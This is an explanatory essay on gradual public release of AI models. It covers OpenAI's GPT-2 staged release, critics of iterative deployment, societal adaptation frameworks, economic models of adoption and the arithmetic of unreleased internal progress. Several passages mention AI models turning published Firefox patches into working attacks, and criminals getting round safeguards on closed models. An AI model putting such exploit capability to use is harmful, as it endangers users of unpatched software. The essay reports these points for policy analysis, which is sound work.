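# Gradual public release of AI models as a way for society to adapt

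## What gradual release means and who has argued for it

Gradual release means putting a series of AI models into public use, each only slightly more capable than the one before. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, is its best-known advocate and calls it "iterative deployment". One argument for it is that people, companies and governments that meet AI in small steps can see roughly where it is going, change their habits and write rules while mistakes still do little harm. If the same progress came in one step, they would have to do all of that at once, with a much more powerful system already in use.

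Some critics think gradual release amounts to testing unfinished products on the public, and one well-funded company set out instead to sell nothing until it had built an AI far beyond human ability. OpenAI's own reasons for releasing models have also shifted since 2019.

### The terms

Several kinds of release sound alike, and writers on the subject don't use the words consistently. Gradual release runs across models: OpenAI published the language model GPT-2 in 2019 and in 2020 opened its much more capable successor, GPT-3, to outside developers. Staged release concerns a single model, which the developer opens to wider groups, or in larger versions, over a set period. GPT-2 is the usual example of this too, because OpenAI put it out in four sizes over nine months. (A survey of release methods, *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023), treats "gradual" and "staged" as one method,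 so older texts need some care.)

Staged release works only while the developer keeps control of the model. The same survey recounts that in 2022 Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as an online service before publishing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it. Somebody leaked the weights 12 days later.

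General release means that any member of the public or any paying customer can use a model, while restricted access limits it to chosen organisations. Stan (2026) reported in *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* that the government had asked OpenAI for an arrangement similar to restricted access, with customer-by-customer approval, for a model named GPT-5.6. About two weeks later, in July 2026, OpenAI went ahead with a general release of its newest models after talks with the Trump administration, according to Smillie (2026) in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S. officials*. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told an interviewer that the company had made "many changes" during those talks.

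Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model in its own work, whether or not the public can use it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company gave limited internal access to a model that can work alone on a problem for very long periods. By November 2026, OpenAI was treating research, internal deployment and external deployment as separate stages, each with its own safeguards, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk*.

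### GPT-2 and the nine months of 2019

OpenAI traces gradual release back to GPT-2, a program trained on eight million web pages to predict the next word of a text. In *Better language models and their implications* (February 2019), OpenAI announced that GPT-2 could write a page or more of coherent prose, but declined to release the full model because it worried about misleading news stories, impersonation, spam and phishing. It published only a much smaller version and withheld the training data and training code. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that some other researchers could reproduce the work. It hoped to give the AI community more time to discuss what such systems would mean.

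In May 2019 OpenAI released the next larger version of GPT-2 and called its method staged release. It said this would let people study the models, discuss their implications and check the effects after each stage. It shared the two largest versions only with partners in AI and security. In August it released a third version, with 774 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model, a rough measure of its size). By then OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. Its research partners at Cornell University had also found that 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had selected the GPT-2 articles from the model's samples to imitate how a disinformation operation would work.

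OpenAI released the full model, with 1.5 billion parameters, in November. Other developers had released larger models since August, but OpenAI kept to its schedule to give the field a complete test case of gradual release. It had seen "no strong evidence of misuse", though partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremist groups could retrain the model to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the model's output, a rate the company thought too low to rely on alone.

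Researchers seem to have done most of the adapting in those nine months. Two other groups adopted similar staged releases, four partner institutions studied misuse, bias and detection, and OpenAI published its detector. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), the company's report on the process, describes the gaps between stages as time for analysing risks and benefits, which is work for specialists. OpenAI had written in February that the public at large would need to become more sceptical of text online, but its later updates contain no evidence that this happened.

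### From holding back to releasing early

OpenAI changed its release method with GPT-3. It kept the weights private and let developers send requests to the model through an API. It did this so that it could respond to abuse and widen access over time, and also because it needed the money. OpenAI later said that it and the wider community had learned several years' worth of lessons about misuse from the API release.

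OpenAI gave the fullest statement of the argument in *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), which argues that a gradual transition to a world with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI systems generally smarter than humans, is better than a sudden one. OpenAI expected powerful AI to make the whole world change faster. It argued that planning for this in the abstract is very hard, because the right decisions depend on the path the technology takes and most expert predictions about it have been wrong. It therefore favored releasing weaker systems first, watching what happens and correcting course, which would leave fewer situations where humanity has "one shot to get it right". Gradual release would also give people time to understand the systems, experience their benefits and drawbacks firsthand, adapt the economy and pass regulation, and would let them work out what they want "while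 the stakes are relatively low".

OpenAI said it would significantly change its plans for gradual release if the balance of benefit and harm shifted, for instance because releases were helping malicious actors or speeding up an unsafe race. It also thought that AI able to accelerate its own progress could bring major changes surprisingly quickly, and that developers might then have to slow down together just to give society time to adapt. This second point matters because spacing out releases doesn't slow down the underlying technology.

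A year later, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for views on models whose weights anyone can download. In its reply, OpenAI (2024) defined iterative deployment as gradually putting increasingly capable AI into people's hands while helping society adjust. OpenAI also introduced a new concern with helping defenders prepare. It expected capabilities that only a few developers had at first to spread widely eventually, so society needed to prepare regardless of what any one company decided. If tests showed that a model posed severe risks, its developer could warn the operators of critical infrastructure, or limit access, before a wide release. OpenAI compared this to security researchers' custom of keeping a software flaw quiet until someone has had time to fix it. The company also said it would not deploy a model that it rated a "High" or "Critical"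 risk unless safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium".

By 2025 OpenAI was justifying gradual release with a claim about how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems. OpenAI had previously pictured a single moment when systems would jump from toy problems to changing the world. Today's weak systems would then be useful mainly for rehearsal. But if AGI comes as a series, the next system resembles the current one, so the way to make it safe is to learn from the current one in use. "In the continuous world view, deployment aids rather than opposes safety," the company wrote. It added that people had seen the release of ChatGPT as a setback or a learning opportunity depending on which view they held.

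Continuous progress helps the public adapt only if OpenAI releases its models in the same small steps in which it builds them. A company can improve its models steadily and still release them in large jumps. Robert Trager, who co-directs the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, also doubted that the progress itself is smooth. He told Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, that iterative deployment works best with very frequent releases and minor changes between them, but that some of OpenAI's systems could differ a lot from anything it had deployed before.

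OpenAI, too, may hold the optimistic view only up to a point. Its *AI progress and recommendations* describes a school of thought in which AI is a "normal technology" that will spread as the printing press and the internet did, giving society a chance to adapt. OpenAI applied that view only to AI at around the capability level of the time.

### Three purposes in one policy

The 2025 statement gives three reasons for iterative deployment: it helps OpenAI learn about safety and misuse, gives society time to adapt, and brings people the benefits of AI. One release can serve all three purposes but doesn't have to, and the policy looks different depending on which purpose it is meant to serve.

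In 2026, OpenAI internally used a long-running model that failed in ways no existing test had captured. The company paused access, built new tests, added monitoring and then restored limited access. It concluded that the experience "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". That seems right for the company's own learning, but the public wasn't using the model, so schools, banks and ministries didn't adjust to it.

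Publishing a model's weights has nearly the reverse effect. Anyone can run the model, so people benefit and society sees what it can do, but the developer can no longer see much of how it is used. OpenAI told the NTIA that it and Microsoft had caught state-backed hackers using its models, and that it could not have disrupted them if they had been running the weights on their own machines.

Society can also benefit from an AI model with almost no adaptation to it. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that if a model became too risky to release, it might withhold the model and release tools or technologies the model had developed. If a company sold drugs designed by such a model, patients would benefit, but neither they nor their government would learn from the drugs how good the model was at other tasks, such as writing malicious software.

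A developer can truthfully say that it deploys iteratively because it learns from use, even if society gets no time to adapt.

### The dispute over GPT-2

When OpenAI first withheld GPT-2, some AI researchers called the decision a smart precaution and others called it a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). In its 2025 statement, OpenAI partly agreed with the sceptics. It said it had treated a weak system with "outsized caution" because it then thought of AGI as a single jump.

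Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, had taken part in the GPT-2 discussions and objected publicly. In posts that Nolan quoted, he wrote that the release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it. OpenAI had released the model in increments and shared lessons at each step, and many security experts had thanked it for the caution. He said none of this depended on expecting AGI to arrive in a jump. He was more bothered by the burden of proof that the new text seemed to set. If caution counts as alarmist until someone produces overwhelming evidence of imminent danger, a company will "just keep shipping". He considered that a very dangerous mentality for advanced AI.

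The documents mostly support Brundage's account of the history. In its February 2019 announcement, OpenAI justified the decision by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and none of its reasons depended on how suddenly AGI might arrive. OpenAI did describe the staged release partly as practice for more powerful models. That fits its 2025 account a little, but such practice makes sense whether one expects progress to be gradual or sudden. When OpenAI described the history of its release policy to the NTIA, only a year before the disputed text, it began with GPT-2.

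It is harder to tell whether the caution was excessive. OpenAI saw no strong evidence of misuse, but it admitted that it could not be aware of every threat. Nine months without such evidence would be expected whether the model was harmless or the staged release worked. The replications are better evidence for the sceptics. If several other groups could rebuild GPT-2 within about six months, withholding it gave less protection than it seemed to, though it may still have allowed time for discussion. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thought it would be a very bad sign for future decisions if people concluded that OpenAI had looked silly without understanding exactly why the decision was a mistake.

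Other critics objected to the policy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Nolan that gradual rollouts may expose the world to harmful capabilities before developers have fully dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". The 2025 text also left out staged deployment, in which a small group tries a model before a larger one does. Trager thought the omission might be used to justify looser standards later. The omission also matters for adaptation, because staged deployment is one way to reduce the disruption from a model that is much more capable than the last.

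### The straight shot

The clearest alternative to gradual release came from Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who co-wrote the company's February 2019 announcement. He left in 2024 and started Safe Superintelligence (SSI), which has raised $3 billion. At its launch, SSI said its goal was a "straight shot" to superintelligence, or AI well beyond human ability. Marketing AI Institute took this to mean that SSI would work in secret for years and then release a final, safe product.

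In November 2025 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Ilya Sutskever whether SSI still planned to build superintelligence before releasing any products. Sutskever replied, "Maybe." He saw merit in the plan because companies in the market have to join a "rat race" that forces difficult trade-offs, while a company without products can focus on research until it is ready to release something. But he gave two reasons SSI might change course. Superintelligence might take a long time to build, and he saw a lot of value in having the most powerful AI out in the world, because seeing an AI do something is "incomparable" with reading an essay about what AI will do.

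Patel argued that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and fixed them, and that gradual access to superintelligence would likewise spread out its impact and help people prepare. Sutskever answered that even a straight shot would end in a gradual release. "Gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan," he said, and the open question was what to release first. He imagined something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little at the start and learns one job after another once deployed. Patel has since gone further, proposing in December 2026 that public release be compulsory (Patel, 2026, *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*).

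This is less of a convergence with OpenAI than it sounds. If the first system released is already a superintelligent learner, the public goes straight to it from whatever it had before, and the system spreads step by step only afterwards. In the terms used above, that is closer to a staged release of one system than to a gradual release of many. It would help a hospital or a law firm adapt to using the system, but it would not have shown anyone beforehand what was coming.

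Later in the conversation, though, Sutskever moved towards OpenAI's position. "I now place more importance on AI being deployed incrementally and in advance," he told Patel, saying he had changed his mind over the previous year. His reason was that most people, including most of those who build powerful AI, find it very hard to imagine and need to be shown it. He predicted that as AI became visibly more powerful, rival companies would start to work together on safety and become much more paranoid, and that governments and the public would want to act. He said only that his change of mind "may" affect the plans of his own company, SSI. He had little obvious commercial reason to argue for incremental release, since SSI had no product to defend, whereas OpenAI earns money from each release and so has an interest in believing that releases are good for the world.

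### OpenAI's position in 2026

OpenAI staff continued to defend the policy in 2026, with more emphasis on society and more conditions. In *Scaling Laws*, a podcast episode from January, Frazier and Reslan (2026) discussed the rationale for the strategy and whether it had always worked as intended; Ziad Reslan works on product policy at OpenAI. In *Our principles*, published in April, Altman (2026) wrote that society has to contend with each successive level of AI capability, understand it and integrate it, and that this "requires time". He called the old fear about GPT-2 "misplaced" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, a more generous view of the 2019 decision than the 2025 statement took. He also wrote that iterative deployment was not meant to be the company's only safety strategy, and that OpenAI might sometimes have to trade some of what AI lets people do for more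 resilience.

In June, Altman and Pachocki (2026) emphasised AI's benefits in *Built for broad benefit*. They compared AI to the electricity that reached rural American towns in the 1920s, and wanted everyone to have as much AI as they need. They also compared adapting to AI with how societies adapted to the car, through seatbelts, traffic laws, driving licences and crash tests. But they expected AI systems that do AI research to set the pace of progress within a few years, and they wanted an international body that could slow the most advanced development when necessary, so that society's defences could keep up. By the end of November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* was calling for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

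## How a release is supposed to help society adapt

The argument for gradual release depends on people using the time after a release to prepare. Seger, Ovadya and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Democratising AI* that releasing a model in stages may give societies "time and notice" to adapt to new capabilities and harden vulnerable systems.

The argument is that a release helps society adapt through a series of steps. People learn what AI can now do by using the new model. Someone then identifies a particular harm or opportunity. An institution such as a school, a company or a parliament chooses a response, and the response takes effect before the next large increase in capability. If any of these steps fails, the release hasn't helped society adapt.

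### Where the chain can break

People can have access to a model without using it. That is probably why researchers did most of the adapting to GPT-2, which, as a bare text predictor, was of little use to a teacher or a bank manager.

People can also use a model without finding out what it can do. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox web browser, describes in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) how AI became good at finding security flaws within "a few short months". This happened partly because the models improved and partly because Mozilla's engineers had learned to steer them, run them at scale and filter out the noise. If a professional security team had to learn how to find this ability, someone who used the same models to write emails would hardly have noticed it. Releasing models in small steps doesn't fully solve this problem. Pilz, Heim and Brown point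 out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that a model's measured performance improves continuously, while abilities that matter in the world, such as solving coding problems, may appear abruptly.

A harm is even harder to identify when AI is only one of its causes. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) argue that AI often contributes to harm much more indirectly, diffusely and unpredictably than smoking or greenhouse gases do. For example, a company that loses data to a fraudulent email may never learn that a language model wrote it.

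Institutions may fail to act even when people widely understand a problem. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to carry out measures against smoking after the damage was widely known. They blame such delays on a lack of shared understanding, institutions without the money or skill to respond, and poor coordination between countries.

Finally, a good response can come too late. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, AI has advanced faster than many of the frameworks for evaluating, governing and adopting it. A rule written for one model may be of little use for a much more capable successor. How much more capable the successor is depends partly on how much progress the developer has kept to itself between releases.

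### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability while holding fixed which capabilities exist and how widely they have spread. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests therefore doesn't count, and neither does restricting who may use it. Bernardi and colleagues call these capability-modifying interventions. The distinction comes from climate policy, which separates cutting emissions from building flood defences.

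Staged release counts as capability-modifying under this distinction, because it changes who has the model and when. Bernardi and colleagues still recommend it because it gives society more time to adapt, but it can't replace that adaptation.

The framework divides the path to harm into five stages: a developer builds a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Society can adapt at the last three stages by avoiding the dangerous use, defending against it to reduce the initial harm, or remedying the damage that follows.

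One of their examples is spear phishing, in which a criminal tries to get into a company's systems by sending its staff emails tailored to each person. Suppose the criminal uses a general-purpose AI model to automate the writing, steals designs from an arms manufacturer and sells them to a foreign state. To help avoid the attack, the manufacturer could have made its employees' names and contact details harder to find. To defend against it, the manufacturer could train staff to recognise such emails, install software that flags them, and let only a few people open the most sensitive files, with a colleague's approval each time. To remedy a theft, it could keep misleading documents on its servers so that the buyer can't trust what it bought. Governments could also give employees who know how to build the weapon less reason to work for the buyer.

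None of these measures changes the AI model, and most would have made sense before it existed. They differ in how long they take to prepare. A company can install an email filter fairly quickly, but reorganising who may open which files takes longer. False documents, the remedy in this example, are useful only if they are already on the server when the thief arrives. Some other remedies can wait until after the harm. In an example of AI-made election propaganda, Bernardi and colleagues mention rerunning the vote, as Germany, India, Malawi and Serbia have done, but urge caution about it.

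To find such measures and keep them current, society has to repeatedly assess the risks, identify and evaluate possible responses, then carry out the chosen ones and measure whether they work. Bernardi and colleagues call the capacity to do this "resilience".

The assessment can sometimes happen before a release. Developers can report large training runs before a model exists, and outside testers can examine the model before the public gets it. Two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, paid for work to harden infrastructure against cyberattacks before AI tools for finding software flaws had spread. Other information comes only from use, such as which industries adopt a model and what goes wrong there. The case for public release is strongest where society needs information that comes only from use.

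The framework is a way of finding possible responses, and its inventors do not claim that the ones they list are worthwhile. They also do not estimate how long each response would take, although whether gradual release works depends on this.

### The timing condition

Notice time is the time between society first seeing a capability and its harmful use becoming widespread. Adaptation succeeds only if

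notice time > time to recognise the harm + time to choose a response + time to carry it out.

The last term has to include reaching the people at risk. A vaccine in a warehouse hasn't protected anyone.

Software security has some of the fastest responses. The AI company Anthropic says its model Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 security flaws in Firefox in two weeks in February 2026. Mozilla rated 14 of them high-severity and shipped fixes to hundreds of millions of users in Firefox 148. Mozilla then got access to a stronger Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview. It fixed 423 security bugs in April, compared with roughly 420 in the previous 14 months combined, as CryptoSlate reported in *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*.

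But a fix protects users only once they install it. Mozilla usually keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after shipping a fix, because some people are slow to update. Attackers can still study the fix itself to work out what it repairs. When Anthropic gave 18 recent Firefox security patches to Mythos Preview, the model built working attacks from eight of them without human help. A model that anyone can download can do this too. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of the research group's findings, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users could receive the update, for roughly $1,000 each. So it takes weeks to ship a fix and months for it to reach the last user. Publishing the fix also leaves everyone who hasn't installed it with less time before attackers can exploit the flaw.

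Laws take much longer. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the Act entered into force in August 2024, with many of its duties applying later. Legislators can save time by starting work on a law before anyone has seen the capability it will govern, but then they have to guess what they are regulating. If they wait to see it, they need several years' notice.

Faster AI progress makes the condition harder to meet because it shortens notice times while leaving most response times about the same. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) ask what would have happened if the past century's technology had arrived in ten years. If everything else had sped up equally, history would have run the same course in less time. But people don't think or learn ten times faster because technology does, and elections and parliamentary sessions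 stay on their usual schedule. They suggest it would be like living through the actual century while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. AI can speed up some responses, as it did at Mozilla, but a legislature seems unlikely to work 14 times faster.

### Why capabilities spread, and the adaptation buffer

Notice time runs out because AI capabilities get cheaper. At first only a few companies can afford to train a model that can do some new thing. Pilz and colleagues describe what happens next with a simple relation,

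performance = A(H(money)),

where H is the amount of computing that a sum of money buys and A is the performance that developers can get out of that computing. Both improve over time. Pilz and colleagues call one consequence the access effect: a given performance costs less each year, so more people can reach it. The other is the performance effect, which means that a given budget buys better performance each year. Small developers therefore catch up with what the leaders could do earlier, while the leaders, who also improve, tend to find the next new capability first.

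The cost of training a model to a given level of ability falls quickly. The price of AI computing halved about every two years between 2006 and 2021, and better image-recognition algorithms halved the computing needed for a given accuracy about every nine months between 2012 and 2022. Together, these trends would cut the cost about 160-fold over four years. The actual fall was similar for one standard image-recognition task, which cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Running a model gets cheaper too. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the price of using a model at least as good as GPT-3.5, which OpenAI released in 2022, fell 500-fold in less than three years. And if a leading developer publishes its model's weights, everyone else can skip the cost of training.

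In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, separates policies aimed at the most advanced models at any given time from policies aimed at a fixed capability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid. Governments can keep track of the most advanced models because few organisations can afford to build them. But a fixed capability keeps getting cheaper, until a gaming computer is enough to run it. To stop it from spreading permanently, a government would have to watch more and more people ever more closely. Toner compares this to a world where making a nuclear weapon takes less uranium each year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land comes under suspicion because of the traces of uranium in the soil.

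Toner instead wants governments to use the period before a dangerous capability spreads, which she calls an adaptation buffer. It begins when people can clearly foresee that AI will soon provide the capability, and ends when the capability is widely available. During that time, governments and companies could build defensive tools with the best models, stockpile protective equipment, improve the detection of disease outbreaks, or help the operators of power and water systems rework their security. Toner says she is no expert in these fields and offers the list only as a sketch. She thinks developers can lengthen the buffer by delaying the capability's wide availability, for example by keeping the weights of new models private for a while, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier.

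Earlier forecasting matters for the argument about releases because the buffer can open before the public has the model. Toner thought in 2025 that it had already opened for AI that helps novices make known pathogens, because OpenAI's own testing had found its models "on the cusp" of giving such help. The warning about that risk came from published test results. A public release could have added to the warning by making the danger more vivid, but it wasn't needed to discover the danger.

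In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measured how long the buffer is for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the best downloadable models with "closed" ones, whose weights their developers keep private. The downloadable models performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. The longer end of the new range comes from simulated attacks on whole networks, which AISI considers weaker evidence than its larger set of short tasks. The downloadable models were also far cheaper to run. A long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's models and an estimated $1.19 with one from DeepSeek, another Chinese company.

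Other measurements differ somewhat. Epoch AI found an average gap of four months across general abilities in the first part of 2026, but put the gap in hacking at six to seven months in October, so it is not clear that the buffer is still shrinking. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with secret questions. Developers of downloadable models may tune them to the public tests, in which case defenders have more time than the scores on those tests suggest.

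Individual developers can add a little time. When Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it delayed publishing the weights by two weeks because of the model's hacking ability and gave selected security partners early access, as Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Two weeks is long enough to fix some known browser flaws but too short for a hospital to replace its old computers.

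These gaps are only a rough guide to how much notice society gets. It may get more, because criminals can need months to learn how to use a new downloadable model, or almost none, if they get round the safeguards on a closed one. Still, a buffer of four to ten months is long enough for patches, staff training and perhaps new purchasing rules, but too short for ordinary legislation. Toner doesn't promise that her strategy will work. If several dangerous capabilities arrive within a few years, alongside economic disruption, she doesn't "particularly like our chances." She also limits her argument to misuse by people, and is less hopeful that society could deal with a loss of control over AI systems by adapting.

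### Does society learn by waiting or by using?

The two purposes of gradual release are to buy time and to learn. Two groups of economists have reached nearly opposite conclusions about learning, mostly because they make different assumptions about where knowledge of harm comes from.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous effects. If it does, every sector using it suffers damage in proportion to how powerful the technology has become, and some sectors can't switch back. For example, Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that once language models are part of secondary education, it may be impossible to remove them even if they turn out to harm learning.

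Nobody knows at the start whether the disaster will come. Let μ be the probability that society assigns to it, and λ the rate at which a disaster would show itself if there is going to be one. While nothing bad happens, μ falls according to

dμ/dt = −λμ(1 − μ).

Acemoglu and Lensman start with a 20% chance of disaster and an average wait of 20 years for it to appear. Under their equation, the chance of disaster falls to about 8% after 20 years without one and 3% after 40.

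A planner who cares about everyone's welfare should let a sector switch only when the gain from switching now exceeds the expected loss from getting stuck. For a technology that suits all sectors equally well, the condition is

N − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g) + (δ − 1)N/(ρ − h)].

N and O are what the sector would produce with the new and the old technology, and they grow at rates h and g respectively. η is the chance that the sector can't switch back, δ is the damage as a multiple of the new technology's output, and ρ is the planner's discount rate. The bracket is the total loss to a sector that can't switch back, which is the old technology's output plus the amount by which the damage exceeds the new technology's output.

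Adoption should therefore start slowly, in the sectors with the least potential for damage, and speed up as the fear of disaster fades. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, adoption takes about 40 years to reach every sector. If the new technology improves at 3.8% a year instead of 2.6%, adoption takes almost 60 years, because the last term of the bracket grows very large as h approaches ρ. A faster-improving technology would do more damage later, and a short delay gives up little compared with the long future in which society could enjoy the technology. This result holds only when the potential damage is large. They also find that private companies will generally adopt too fast, since they bear only part of the damage.

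This supports slow adoption, but it gives no reason to release anything in order to learn, because the equation for μ doesn't include the amount of adoption. In the model, society would become just as well informed if no sector used the technology, and the only benefit of going slowly is that fewer sectors get trapped. Acemoglu and Lensman defend the assumption as a simplification, on the grounds that people can gradually recognise many misuses without widespread adoption. They grant in their conclusion that early adoption might teach society something, and leave that to future work. Their gradualism also differs from OpenAI's. They want one technology to spread slowly from sector to sector, whereas a chatbot on general release is available in every sector on the same day, however little it improves on the last one.

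Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the assumption about learning. There are two periods, and in each a planner chooses how much AI to adopt, from none (0) to full adoption (1). Each unit of adoption brings a benefit b. With probability μ, AI is harmful and each unit also does damage d, which is larger than b. If AI is harmful, the chance that the planner finds out during the first period equals x, the amount adopted in that period. If no harm comes to light, the planner's new estimate of the probability is

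μ(1 − x) / [μ(1 − x) + 1 − μ].

The planner learns the true value for certain under full adoption, but learns nothing by waiting if there is no adoption, because x is then zero and the estimate stays at μ.

Suppose the planner can withdraw AI if it proves harmful. Full adoption then has an expected value of

b − μd + β(1 − μ)b,

where β is the weight the planner gives to the second period. The first part is the expected result of the trial. The rest is the benefit of continuing if AI turns out to be safe. The total is positive whenever μ is below (1 + β)b/(d + βb). Take a benefit of 1, a damage of 4 and a β of 0.9. A planner who couldn't learn would adopt AI only if the chance of harm were below 25%. A planner who learns from use should accept up to about 39%, because a loss in the first period can be worth the information. In Gans's account, then, even a moderately pessimistic society should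 try the technology.

The conclusion changes again if adoption can't be reversed. The table shows how Gans expects learning to change first-period adoption, compared with a world where nobody learns. An optimist here is someone who expects AI's benefits to exceed its damage.

| How society learns | If it can withdraw AI | If it can't withdraw AI |
|---|---|---|
| From use | Adopt more | Optimists adopt less; pessimists may adopt more |
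| From time or laboratory tests | No change | Optimists adopt less or the same; pessimists don't change |

In Gans's model, conditions most favour release when the planner can withdraw AI and learns from its use, but the best choice then is to adopt it fully or not at all. Partial adoption makes sense only when the planner learns from use and use is hard to undo. Much of this follows from Gans's assumption that the chance of discovering harm rises in proportion to use. If a trial in 50 schools would show most of what a national rollout would show, a small start looks better than he allows.

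Which assumption about learning is right probably depends on the harm. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, a summary of Gans's work, names misinformation, disruption to education and the replacement of workers as harms that are hard to assess without real use. These harms depend on how millions of people react to the technology and to each other. Gans points out that AI might discourage students by making assessment harder, but might over time give them new and more personal ways to learn. Laboratory tests could not easily show which effect is larger. By contrast, AISI measured hacking ability on simulated networks, and those tests would have worked as well on an unreleased model. Learning is therefore a good reason to release a model that may change schools and offices, but a weak reason to release one whose main danger is hacking.

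Both economic models also leave out slow institutions. The planner may not know about a harm, but once it does, it acts immediately wherever action is possible. In Gans's example, with a 35% chance of harm, full adoption is worth about 0.19 because the planner withdraws AI as soon as the harm appears. If the planner finds out but can't act until the second period is over, full adoption is worth −0.76, and the highest acceptable chance of harm drops from 39% to 25%, the same as when the planner learns nothing from use.

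## How hidden progress becomes a sudden public step

In both economic models, the planner can see how good the technology has become before deciding how much of it to adopt. A school or a parliament sees only the models developers have released, while the developers are already working with newer ones. How much changes on the day of a release therefore depends partly on how fast AI improves inside the developer and partly on when the developer releases the improvements.

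### The arithmetic

Suppose a developer's best internal model improves at a steady rate r, and the developer releases a model every T months. If the release lag is always the same, two successive public models are also T months apart in the developer's own history, so

public step = r × T.

The length of the lag doesn't affect the size of the step. A developer that always releases a capability a year after reaching it gives the public steps of the same size as one that always waits a month, only eleven months later. The lag does determine the internal-public gap, which is r × lag on the day of a release and grows until the next one.

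The steps change size when the lag changes. If the lag shrinks by D months between two releases, the second model is T + D months further along in the developer's history than the first, and

public step = r × (T + D).

If the lag grows instead, D is negative and the step is smaller than usual. The developer accumulates unreleased progress, which reaches the public when the lag shrinks again.

Epoch AI provides a rough value for r. Its index combines many tests of AI into a single scale of general capability. Its September 2026 analysis found that the highest score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, which is roughly the gap between OpenAI's o3 (April 2025) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April 2026). The table applies this rate, and double this rate, to a developer that releases a model every three months.

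| Release lag | Public step at 14 points a year | Gap on release day | Public step at 28 points a year | Gap on release day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at 3 months | 3.5 | 3.5 | 7 | 7 |
| Stays at 12 months | 3.5 | 14 | 7 | 28 |
| Grows from 12 to 13 months | 2.3 | 15.2 | 4.7 | 30.3 |
| Falls from 12 to 3 months | 14 | 3.5 | 28 | 7 |

When the lag falls from twelve months to three, the public gets nine months of stored progress on top of the usual three. At 14 points a year, that makes a step of 14 points instead of 3.5. The developer could make the step smaller by reducing the lag gradually. If it spread the reduction over six quarterly releases, each step would be 5.25 points. But it would then spend a year and a half releasing models it knew were out of date, and a rival might release something better in the meantime.

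When the lag grows, public progress slows, just as it would if AI research had run into difficulties, so outsiders may relax while the gap widens. A growing lag also makes r hard to estimate. Epoch AI's trend is based on released models, so it matches the rate of internal progress only if lags have stayed about the same. If the lag had grown by one month every four months, internal models would have been improving by nearly 19 points a year while public ones improved by 14.

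If progress speeds up, the same lag produces a larger hidden gap. At 28 points a year, a developer with a twelve-month lag is 28 points ahead of the public on release day, and would have to cut the lag to six months to keep the gap at 14. The public wouldn't notice the change at first, because for a year after progress doubled, every newly released model would date from before the doubling. The steps would stay at 3.5 points while the gap grew from 14 to 28. If the lag then fell to three months, the next step would be 28 points, eight times the usual size.

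A doubling of the rate is plausible. Epoch AI found that the record rose by only 6 points a year among the models that came before "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer.

So far, most public steps have been small. Thirteen models in Epoch AI's analysis set a new record for reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, and the average step between them was about 2 points. The largest was 6 points, from OpenAI's o1-mini to its o1 in December 2024. The steps were small partly because several companies took turns setting the record. If one company holds back its best model, the public still gets whatever its closest rival releases. A large public step therefore requires either one developer with a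 long lead or several that hold back at the same time.

### Index points and social effects

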